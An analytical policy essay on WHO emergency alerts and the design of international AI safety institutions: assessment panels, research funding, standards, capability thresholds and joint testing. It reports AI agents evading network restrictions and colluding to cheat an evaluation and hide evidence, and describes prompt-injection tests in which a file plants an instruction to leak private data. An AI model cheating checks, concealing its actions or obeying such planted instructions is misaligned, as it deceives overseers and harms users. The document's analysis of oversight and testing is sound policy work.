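On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority about cases of viral pneumonia. An online disease-reporting service had also spotted the cluster. Prompted by these reports rather than an official notification, the WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by then, but the first sequence became public only on 11 January, and the WHO had no power to demand it sooner.

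The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Tedros waited, visited Beijing, reconvened the committee and made the declaration on 30 January, 30 days after the first notice.

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that the committee had enough evidence at its first meeting for a declaration. The panel was harsher on governments, most of which took a wait-and-see approach in February 2020. A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations found most of the text sound and blamed much of the failure on states that had not implemented it.

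The WHO's main defence was that it declared the emergency when fewer than 100 cases, and no deaths, were known outside China. Governments still had time to act, and several in East Asia did. This is a persuasive defence of the declaration's timing, since an earlier one would have gained eight days and many governments lost a month or more afterwards. It is a less persuasive defence of the WHO's conduct in January, when it publicly praised China's openness while its own staff were struggling to get data. An organisation that needs a government's consent for information has a strong motive to flatter that government, which is one reason some reformers have proposed separating the WHO's political work from its scientific work.

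### A faster alarm in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a conflict-ridden province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where four health workers had died within four days. A provincial laboratory ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. The national laboratory identified a rarer species, Bundibugyo virus, on 15 May, and Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day. The WHO (2026) published its first account of the outbreak while it was still following up on the formal notifications.

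Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, after consulting both governments. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists his reasons, which match each part of the definition. The event was extraordinary, partly because the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment and the true number of infections was unknown. The virus had already crossed a border. Several countries would have to cooperate to find out how far it had spread and to control it.

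Tedros told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The Regulations allow this when the affected states agree, because the committee then only has to advise on the recommendations. The committee met on 19 May and supported him. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out the temporary recommendations on 22 May.

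| Emergency | First notice or alert | Declaration | Days | Reported cases at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 confirmed |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

The improvement is real, though three events are too few to prove a trend and each disease was different. Much of the remaining delay came before the alert. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, three weeks before laboratory confirmation. Health Policy Watch's *DRC Ebola outbreak may be much larger than currently reported* quoted the African Union's health agency, which put the delay at four weeks and blamed it for extensive uncontrolled spread. No rule about declarations can shorten this delay, because detecting an outbreak takes nurses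 who suspect the right disease and a laboratory with the right test. Raising the alarm therefore depends partly on supportive work in poorer countries.

The fast alarm did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November the WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the DRC. Uganda had the same warning and did far better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) recorded no new cases there after 16 July. Uganda had only imported cases at first and had no war in the affected area, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that what happens in the affected country matters more than whether WHO raises the alarm a few days earlier or later.

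### New rules since COVID-19

States proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations after COVID-19 and adopted a much smaller set in June 2024. The main change to the alarm is a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies only to communicable diseases and requires all of the following:

- the disease has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds those states' health capacity, or is at high risk of doing so
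- it causes serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it needs rapid international action involving the whole of government and society

During COVID-19, many governments reacted less to the January declaration than to Tedros calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no legal effect at the time. The new alert level defines the term and sets a procedure for using it, but because it is the highest level, it is the last warning to be issued. States again rejected an early alert for events that fall short of an emergency.

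The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and they set up a committee of states to discuss implementation. The committee has no power to judge compliance. The United States and the European Union had wanted something stronger.

The opt-out rule brought the amendments into force on 19 September 2025, a year after the formal notice, without any ratifications. That is quick for international law, but eleven states rejected the amendments in time, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of the eleven said they only needed parliamentary approval and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political objections. Different versions of the Regulations now apply to different states, and declaring a pandemic emergency would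 rest on a definition that some important countries have not accepted.

On 20 May 2025 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the WHO describes as the first of its kind. It covers prevention, research, manufacturing and supply, and expressly denies the WHO authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Governments cannot yet sign it because they have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

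The dispute resembles Indonesia's in 2007. Countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would set aside a share of the resulting products. The Agreement's target is 20% of production during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody can enforce a promise made by an unknown user. Both sides have a point, since registration slows research, but anonymous access would leave the countries that supply the pathogens relying largely on users' goodwill.

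*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the September round ended without consensus, even on basic matters such as which laboratories and databases should take part. The negotiators had already failed to finish by the Assembly of May 2026. In November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The Agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

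### Money and the American withdrawal

The WHO's income comes mainly from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are membership dues, which depend largely on each country's wealth and which the WHO can spend on anything the Assembly has approved. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and others, and most donors specify what the money is for. Dues have supplied less than a fifth of the total in recent years, so donors can in practice change which of the 22 functions get priority by choosing which to fund, without any amendment to the Constitution.

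In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps until they equal half of the 2022–23 core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved increases of 20% in 2023 and again in 2025. Even so, the WHO could not make up for the loss of its largest donor, the United States, which had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, mostly in voluntary funds. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and unfairly high US payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Members cut the planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the WHO planned to shed almost a quarter of its staff.

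The WHO's Constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave, on condition that it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. It gave the notice but left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, and the WHO has no practical way to collect them.

Emergency response has the same problem, because its contingency fund also depends on voluntary contributions. The fund was created after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and it let Tedros release $3.9 million without waiting for an appeal when Ebola returned in May 2026.

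## Research and scientific assessment

Laboratories in the WHO's influenza network produce new findings about viruses, and twice a year the network's experts meet to decide what the findings mean for the next vaccine. Proposals for an AI body often group both kinds of work under "research", although the two need different staff, different access to models and different kinds of independence.

### Two jobs under one name

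Scientific assessment needs people who can read a large literature, weigh it and write clearly. Many can do this part-time and keep their university jobs. The team can also be small. Two lead writers and a writing group of eleven, supported by advisers, wrote one of the updates to the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2025). Assessors work mostly from published evidence, so they do not need special access to models. But readers must be able to trust that no government or company shaped the conclusions, because most cannot check the evidence themselves.

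New safety research needs full-time scientists and engineers, a lot of computing power, and models to study. Researchers can run many tests through the interface that customers use, but not one method described in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In that method, researchers train a small program to read a model's internal activity and judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can try this on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Political neutrality matters less in research than in assessment, since other scientists can repeat an experiment, but researchers still need the freedom to choose their own questions and to publish results that a developer dislikes.

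One team should not do both research and scientific assessment, because it would be assessing its own experiments. A mandate can put both functions in the same organisation if it gives them separate staff and budgets.

### Who writes the assessments and who can change them

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and his team recruited the writers. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed. Advisers could comment, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, and the United States then declined to endorse it.

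The UN Panel follows a more formal process. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel for content. In the preliminary report, the members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

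Neither process lets governments edit the text. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does let governments edit its summaries, which they approve line by line. In April 2014, while approving the summary of an IPCC report on reducing emissions, governments removed charts that showed emissions by countries' income group. The charts stayed in the full report, which is far longer and which fewer ministers read. The advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government cannot easily disown a text it has approved. But approval takes days of negotiation, and the delay would harm an AI assessment more than it harms a climate assessment.

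Scientists can also soften their own text. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the Panel had deliberately been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This protects the Panel from embarrassing mistakes, but a well-founded worry shared by ten of the forty members might never reach a government. The Panel says its task is to document disagreements as well as consensus, so it could publish minority views with the reasons for them. A mandate could require this, and could also require assessors to publish the comments on their drafts and their replies, so that anyone could see which warnings were removed and at whose request.

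### How often they appear

The International AI Safety Report began as a yearly publication, with its first full edition in January 2025. By October, Bengio and his lead writers had decided that a single annual report could not keep up. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why they were publishing a shorter "Key Update". The *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives its publication date as 15 October. The department's page for the *Second key update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November. The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026, in time for the summit in New Delhi (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

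The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). The Panel has so far worked about as fast as the Safety Report's team did in 2025, though it has a much shorter track record.

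A report published quickly can still rely on old evidence. The preliminary report cites results from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers when the tasks took up to two hours. Developers had replaced the models in the original study long before July 2026. The Panel knew this and told readers to treat the results as a minimum. That is the right way to use old data, but a minister learns from it only that current models are better by an unknown amount.

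A worse gap involved events that only a developer knew about. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that OpenAI's agents were already getting around network restrictions in May 2026. The Panel published its preliminary report more than a month later but could not take this into account, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet disclosed anything. More frequent reports would not have helped, because assessors who depend on public evidence have to wait for companies to release it.

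Assessments could still make ordinary delays visible by stating the cutoff date for evidence and naming the newest models covered. If developers have replaced most of those models by the day of publication, the assessment describes past technology rather than current technology. One possible remedy is to update assessments after publication, as the Panel planned to do with its September brief. The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version and promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available so that readers can see what has changed.

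### Can humans keep control of AI agents?

Both groups of experts have written about loss of control, and the three publications from 2026 show how far their answers differ.

| Publication | What "loss of control" refers to | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Current systems lack the abilities this would take but are improving in relevant ones; experts disagree about how likely it is |
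| UN Panel's preliminary report, July | Losing control of one or more AI agents | The risk grows as agents gain independence, and current oversight cannot adequately manage it |
| UN Panel's brief, September | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | The main conditions for it came together in a real incident; no estimate of probability or timing |

The conclusions in the last column changed within seven months partly because of new evidence and partly because the definitions differ. A minister who read only that column might think the scientists had simply changed their minds. In February, most examples of agents defying instructions came from laboratory tests, but by September the experts could also study the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not a loss of control under the February definition, because OpenAI stopped its agents, but it arguably was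 under the September definition, at least for a while. The Panel did not call it a loss of control, but described it as a warning of one possible route to that outcome.

The brief's most useful contribution is its distinction between two kinds of failure, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, which developers can often fix by making it more competent. A capable system may also consistently pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. Greater competence can make this problem worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The Panel put the Hugging Face case in the second category because the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

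The case for that reading is good but not conclusive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR and wider research, and made no inspection of its own. It also found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A single incident is not enough to determine how much weight each lesson deserves. A better-sealed test environment might have contained agents with the same goals, and nobody would then have learned about those goals.

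Answering that last question requires experiments, such as training similar agents in different ways and comparing how often they cheat. No assessment panel has the mandate or equipment to run such experiments.

### Agendas, grants and laboratories

The cheapest way to encourage new research is to agree on what needs doing. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and drew up a list of priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. They divided the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updated the list in July 2026. Its priorities for risk assessment include the risk of losing control of AI and secure infrastructure for evaluation, which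 should let outsiders test a model without being able to steal it.

A list of research priorities helps young researchers choose a subject and helps funders spot gaps. Rivals can sign it because it commits them to nothing, but this also means an unpopular priority can stay on the list for years while nobody works on it. An international body could publish each year how much money and how many teams each priority has attracted.

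Pooled grants can achieve more because they overcome free-riding. A country that stood to gain $3 million from a detection method would have little reason to spend $10 million developing it alone, but ten such countries could develop it by paying $1 million each into a common fund. Scientists would choose the priorities, teams from any country could apply, outside reviewers would rank the proposals, and the winners would have to publish their methods. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a similar programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

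A fund can back several methods at once and stop funding those that fail. However, grants do not give researchers access to closed models, and a developer that contributes to the fund may not want to pay for research that embarrasses it. The second problem is fairly easy to solve by letting companies contribute but giving them no vote on proposals.

The most ambitious option is a joint laboratory, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described. It could run experiments too big for a university, such as training a series of models from scratch to see when deceptive behaviour first appears. The concerns Ho and colleagues raised, about access to models and about drawing talent away from developers, are still serious.

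Access remains difficult because so much of the field is private. According to the Panel's preliminary report, companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. That year, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. A joint laboratory in a neutral country would therefore depend on foreign companies for its models and probably for much of its computing.

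Developers might accept an arrangement that began with older models. A developer would install one on secure machines at the laboratory, where approved researchers could run experiments on it but not copy it. Before publication, the developer would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out trade secrets or fix a weakness that criminals could exploit. It could ask for a delay but could not veto the paper. Findings about older models will not always hold for newer ones, so the laboratory would need to repeat its most important experiments when developers released the next generation.

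When safety researchers leave AI companies for an international laboratory, the companies lose staff and the researchers may lose influence over new models. A researcher inside a company can sometimes get a model changed before its release. At an international laboratory she can publish more freely, but she may not see new models until they are released. The loss would be greatest at the companies with the smallest safety teams. Appointments of one or two years, after which researchers return to their employers, would reduce the damage, as would recruiting from universities and training newcomers. Even so, a laboratory that hired quickly would almost certainly take people from developers, because many of the specialists work there.

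Founders should start with grants and a small secure facility for studying closed models. A large laboratory makes sense only if the funded research turns up important questions that small teams cannot answer.

### Research that rivals can share

American and Chinese scientists already write AI papers together, but some officials fear that joint safety work would help the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the subject of the research. It considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

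Suppose American and Chinese researchers work on a way for a company to prove how much computing power it used to train a model without revealing the model. The method would not make any model more dangerous, and the researchers could develop it on small public models without exposing secrets. The third criterion is harder to meet because one side might hide a flaw in the shared software, so each side would have to inspect all of it. But joint work is nearly necessary here, because neither side would trust a tool that the other had built alone.

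Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps for running a test or for shutting down an agent that has left its test environment. They contain little that a rival could exploit, and a protocol for stopping an agent is more useful if foreign companies follow it too.

The same criteria rule out some joint work that seems equally valuable. Testing together whether a model can help someone design a pathogen would require each side to share dangerous knowledge and reveal what its best models can do. Each country should run such tests at home or with close allies. Research into the inner workings of models is a borderline case, because understanding a model better can help developers make it more capable as well as safer. Joint teams could probably do this work on openly released models, which both sides already have.

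These are technical judgements, and a government can still refuse for political reasons. The three criteria are most useful to a drafter for screening proposals. An international fund that applied them could finance Chinese and American teams together on some subjects and separately on others, and explain the difference to both governments.

### One assessment or two

The UN Panel's work partly overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, although the UN denies that the Panel duplicates other work. The UN contrasts the Panel's continuing assessments with "one-off reports", but that series has had two editions and two updates. Bengio leads both efforts, and Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, who worked on the 2026 edition, also sit on the Panel. The Panel cites that edition for several findings. This overlap is not improper, but when the two agree, a government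 should not count the agreement as two independent opinions.

Merging the two assessments would save the time of people who are in short supply. It would also give one definition of loss of control instead of two, and stop governments from quoting whichever text suits them. Developers would brief only one group of assessors and might share more with it.

Those are good reasons, but the case for keeping both is stronger for now. The overlap is small, at four people out of 40, although it includes the most influential one. The two also serve different readers. The Panel answers to all UN members and covers languages, farming, jobs and children's rights as well as safety. The Safety Report focuses on general-purpose AI and its risks, and would probably lose much of that detail inside a UN document.

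Both are also politically fragile. The Panel relies on donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for the preliminary report). The General Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms in 2027. The Safety Report has depended heavily on British support. If either loses its backing, governments will still have the other.

The two existing assessment bodies could get most of the benefits of a merger by agreeing on definitions, sharing a library of evidence and staggering their reports so that one appears about every six months. A merger would become the better choice if the same people came to write most of both reports, because readers would be getting the same opinion twice. In either case, a new AI safety body would do more good by getting developers to give the existing assessors unpublished evidence than by starting a third assessment.

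## Safety standards and checking compliance

Safety standards are agreed rules on which tests an AI developer should run, who should see the results and what result should stop a release. Without them, a developer that took seriously a scientific panel's warning that AI agents are becoming harder to control would have to decide these things itself.

### Three kinds of standard

Measurement standards set out how to test a model. For example, the guidance that the institutes' network completed in July 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators score every model they compare by the same criteria.

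Risk management standards cover how a developer organises its work, such as who looks for dangers and who can halt a release. ISO/IEC 23894, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives general guidance of this kind. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

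In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists proposed several "red lines", or limits that define what is unacceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists them. One is that no AI system should be able, on its own, to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An evaluator could not apply this limit as it stands, because there is no agreement on how large a loss counts as serious or which test would show that a model could cause one.

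An international body should start with measurement. Governments can agree on how to run a test even if they disagree about how much risk to take, and a limit has no clear meaning until they agree on the test. Risk management can follow soon after, since general guidance already exists. Limits should come last because they also require a political decision about which risks are worth taking.

Measurement standards have to be public, because other countries cannot repeat a test if they don't know what it is. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

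### One model, two scores

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the test conditions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents the test to the model and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The benchmark does not test for dangerous abilities.

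ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

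| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the gap in these rows ranges from 36 to 62 points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000, so spending does not explain the gap.

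OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July, before Astra's launch, that the Standard harness understated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but customers do use the two settings. Many reports mixed results from different harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that its own coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose about eightfold, which is still a huge improvement but smaller than the nearly thirteenfold rise those reports implied.

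Suppose governments agreed that any model scoring above 80% on a hacking test must undergo outside review before release. If that test depended on the harness as much as ARC-AGI-3 does, one honest laboratory would send the model for review and another would release the same model without it. The governments would first have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the budget, because moving the limit to 70% or 90% would not solve the problem.

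Evaluators should choose a harness to suit their purpose. A common harness is better for comparing companies. To check a safety limit, evaluators should use whatever setup gets the best performance out of the model, because an attacker can do the same. NAAIMES guidance similarly keeps the scoring constant but allows evaluators to adapt their prompts and settings when they want to know what a model can do. The drawback is that an evaluator who tries harder will get a higher score, so the standard should also specify a minimum amount of effort.

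### What the institutes found by testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run before the network's launch in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this trial as a proof of concept. The next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

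*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which dealt with agents. Nine of the network's ten members took part. The United States did not, although the exercise used some American testing software.

Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The testers gave two models simulated tools and a series of tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone the user's private data. Human reviewers marked each attempt pass or fail. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%.

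An agent could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless task, so these figures do not show that every failure was dangerous. The Canadian team found the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents sometimes looked safer because they used the tools too poorly to finish the harmful task. The team expected these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good standard would therefore report safety and competence separately, because a single pass rate mixes the two.

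The exercise also tested AI models as judges, since people cannot mark millions of results by hand. The models' ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. One model's output identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still classified the agent's response as an outright refusal.

In the other half of the exercise, British, European and Australian teams ran two models on 119 hacking tasks. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference, but Seah and colleagues warned that it might matter for more capable models, which could make better use of the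 extra capacity.

The July guidance covers some of these problems. For example, it advises evaluators to check automatic marking against human judgement. But it leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. UK AISI said the network would pay particular attention to agents next, which is the right priority because agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

### From a draft to a rule

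Suppose an international body wants a standard test of whether an agent can break into a company's network without human help. Specialists from the national institutes should write the first draft, because they have run similar tests. NIST's AI consortium already does this kind of drafting for AI standards. It prepares "zero drafts", which NIST describes as preliminary but as thorough as possible, and submits them to the standards process led by the private sector. Developers should comment on the hacking test but not control its text, because the test could delay their own products.

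At least two institutes should then try the draft on the same model without seeing each other's results. If one gets 30% and the other 60%, the draft is not ready.

Who has to agree next depends on the forum. The institutes' network needs only its own members' agreement. It went from a published list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 to finished guidance in July. At ISO and IEC, each country has one national body with an equal vote. ISO approves a final draft if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The whole process often takes about three years.

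A published standard is voluntary until a law makes it binding, for example by requiring developers to report their results on the hacking test. A government can also require these results from any company that wants to sell it AI services. This is usually quicker than passing a law and also applies to foreign developers, but it only affects companies that want the government's business.

Revision is the part of ordinary standards procedure that suits AI worst. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI was still explaining why its model had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, and by September its next model had a nearly perfect score. The body's mandate should require it to replace a test within a few months once the leading models all score near the top, because the test no longer distinguishes between them.

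Legislators must decide which edition of a standard their law refers to. Naming the 2026 edition lets developers go on using an obsolete test after the body replaces it, while naming "the latest edition" lets foreign experts change national law without a vote. One compromise is for each revision to take effect after a short notice period unless the national regulator objects, much like the opt-out rule for the International Health Regulations.

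### Which states should write which standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of states that could write standards together. The criteria are responsiveness (how quickly a group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
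|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the US and its allies) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier AI |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

The reasoning is that like-minded governments can agree on how much risk to accept, rivals can agree on procedures that build trust, and a worldwide committee is best for standards that everyone needs to use, such as common terms. The three groups could work at the same time, and the allied governments could later submit their standards to ISO and IEC.

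The analysis is convincing about speed but less so about thresholds. A threshold that only American allies accept would not cover Chinese developers, the closest rivals of the American ones, so American companies would argue that obeying it puts them at a disadvantage. The analysis also treats measurement and safety thresholds as one category. It would be better to separate them, because Chinese institutes could adopt a test written in London or Singapore without accepting anyone else's view of what score is too high.

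The example given for the worldwide committee is also doubtful because, according to the same analysis, NIST thinks methods for interpreting models need more basic research before anyone standardises them.

In August 2024, the ISO/IEC committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members. It had published 31 AI standards and was developing 35 more, mostly on general matters such as terminology and risk management rather than the specific dangers of frontier models. Most ISO and IEC standards cost money to read, which is a much greater barrier for regulators in poor countries than for companies.

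The European Union has gone further than ISO and IEC towards rules for frontier AI. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so a company that ignores the code needs another way to comply.

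The code is mainly a risk management standard with some measurement requirements. NAAIMES points out that the code requires developers to show that their tests measure what they should, that the results apply outside the test and that others can reproduce them. But developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's oversight. The EU therefore does not yet have common limits, though it has a legal framework that could include them.

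### How a capability threshold works

Suppose the danger is that criminals with little training will use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. Specialists first write down how the attack would unfold and which steps now require an expert. They then choose a test of those steps, specify its conditions and set a threshold, such as success in 20% of attempts. Because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and developers may improve the model before the next test, the specialists also set a warning level at 10%. Finally, they decide which safeguards would make a model above the threshold acceptable, such as offering its hacking abilities only to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

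A red line, by contrast, marks an ability that no safeguard makes acceptable. A training compute threshold is based on how much calculation a developer used to train the model. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Compute is easier to measure than ability but is a poor guide to danger, so a compute threshold works best for choosing which models to test.

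Schuett and colleagues, working with the OECD and researchers at Oxford, surveyed experts about thresholds in autumn 2024. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings of statements about what a company should do after crossing a capability threshold.

| Action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 1.23 |
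| Notify the company's board | 1.20 |
| Notify an independent public body | 1.16 |
| Notify the government | 1.04 |
| Prepare a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) | 0.97 |
| Pause development and deployment if it cannot add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |

Experts in the survey gave the most support of any statement to the view that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and the least to the view that companies alone should set them (−1.43). They also opposed letting governments alone set them (−0.42) and preferred panels drawn from several groups (1.08). They agreed that the limitations of current tests make thresholds hard to set (1.21) and that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which abilities (1.13).

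These averages hide a disagreement that matters for a mandate. Private-sector respondents rated notifying an independent public body only 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. The sample was also lopsided, since about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledged that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

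Even so, the results suggest that when a threshold is crossed, the developer should first have to add safeguards and report to an outside body, which could then convene the governments concerned. An automatic pause will be harder to agree on, and with present tests, a faulty result might sometimes trigger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted their own thresholds by 2025, but they can also change them.

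### Checking a developer's claims

A developer might claim that it tested a new model before release, that the model scored 8% on the agreed hacking test, and that the company is not keeping a stronger model secret. No single method can check all three claims.

Auditors can examine the first claim by reading test records and interviewing staff. They can establish whether the company followed its own procedures and who approved the release. However, they may not see records that the company hides, and a test can be poor even if it is well documented.

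Outside evaluators need to run the test themselves to check the score. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the institute versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which matters because a model that refuses to hack may still be able to.

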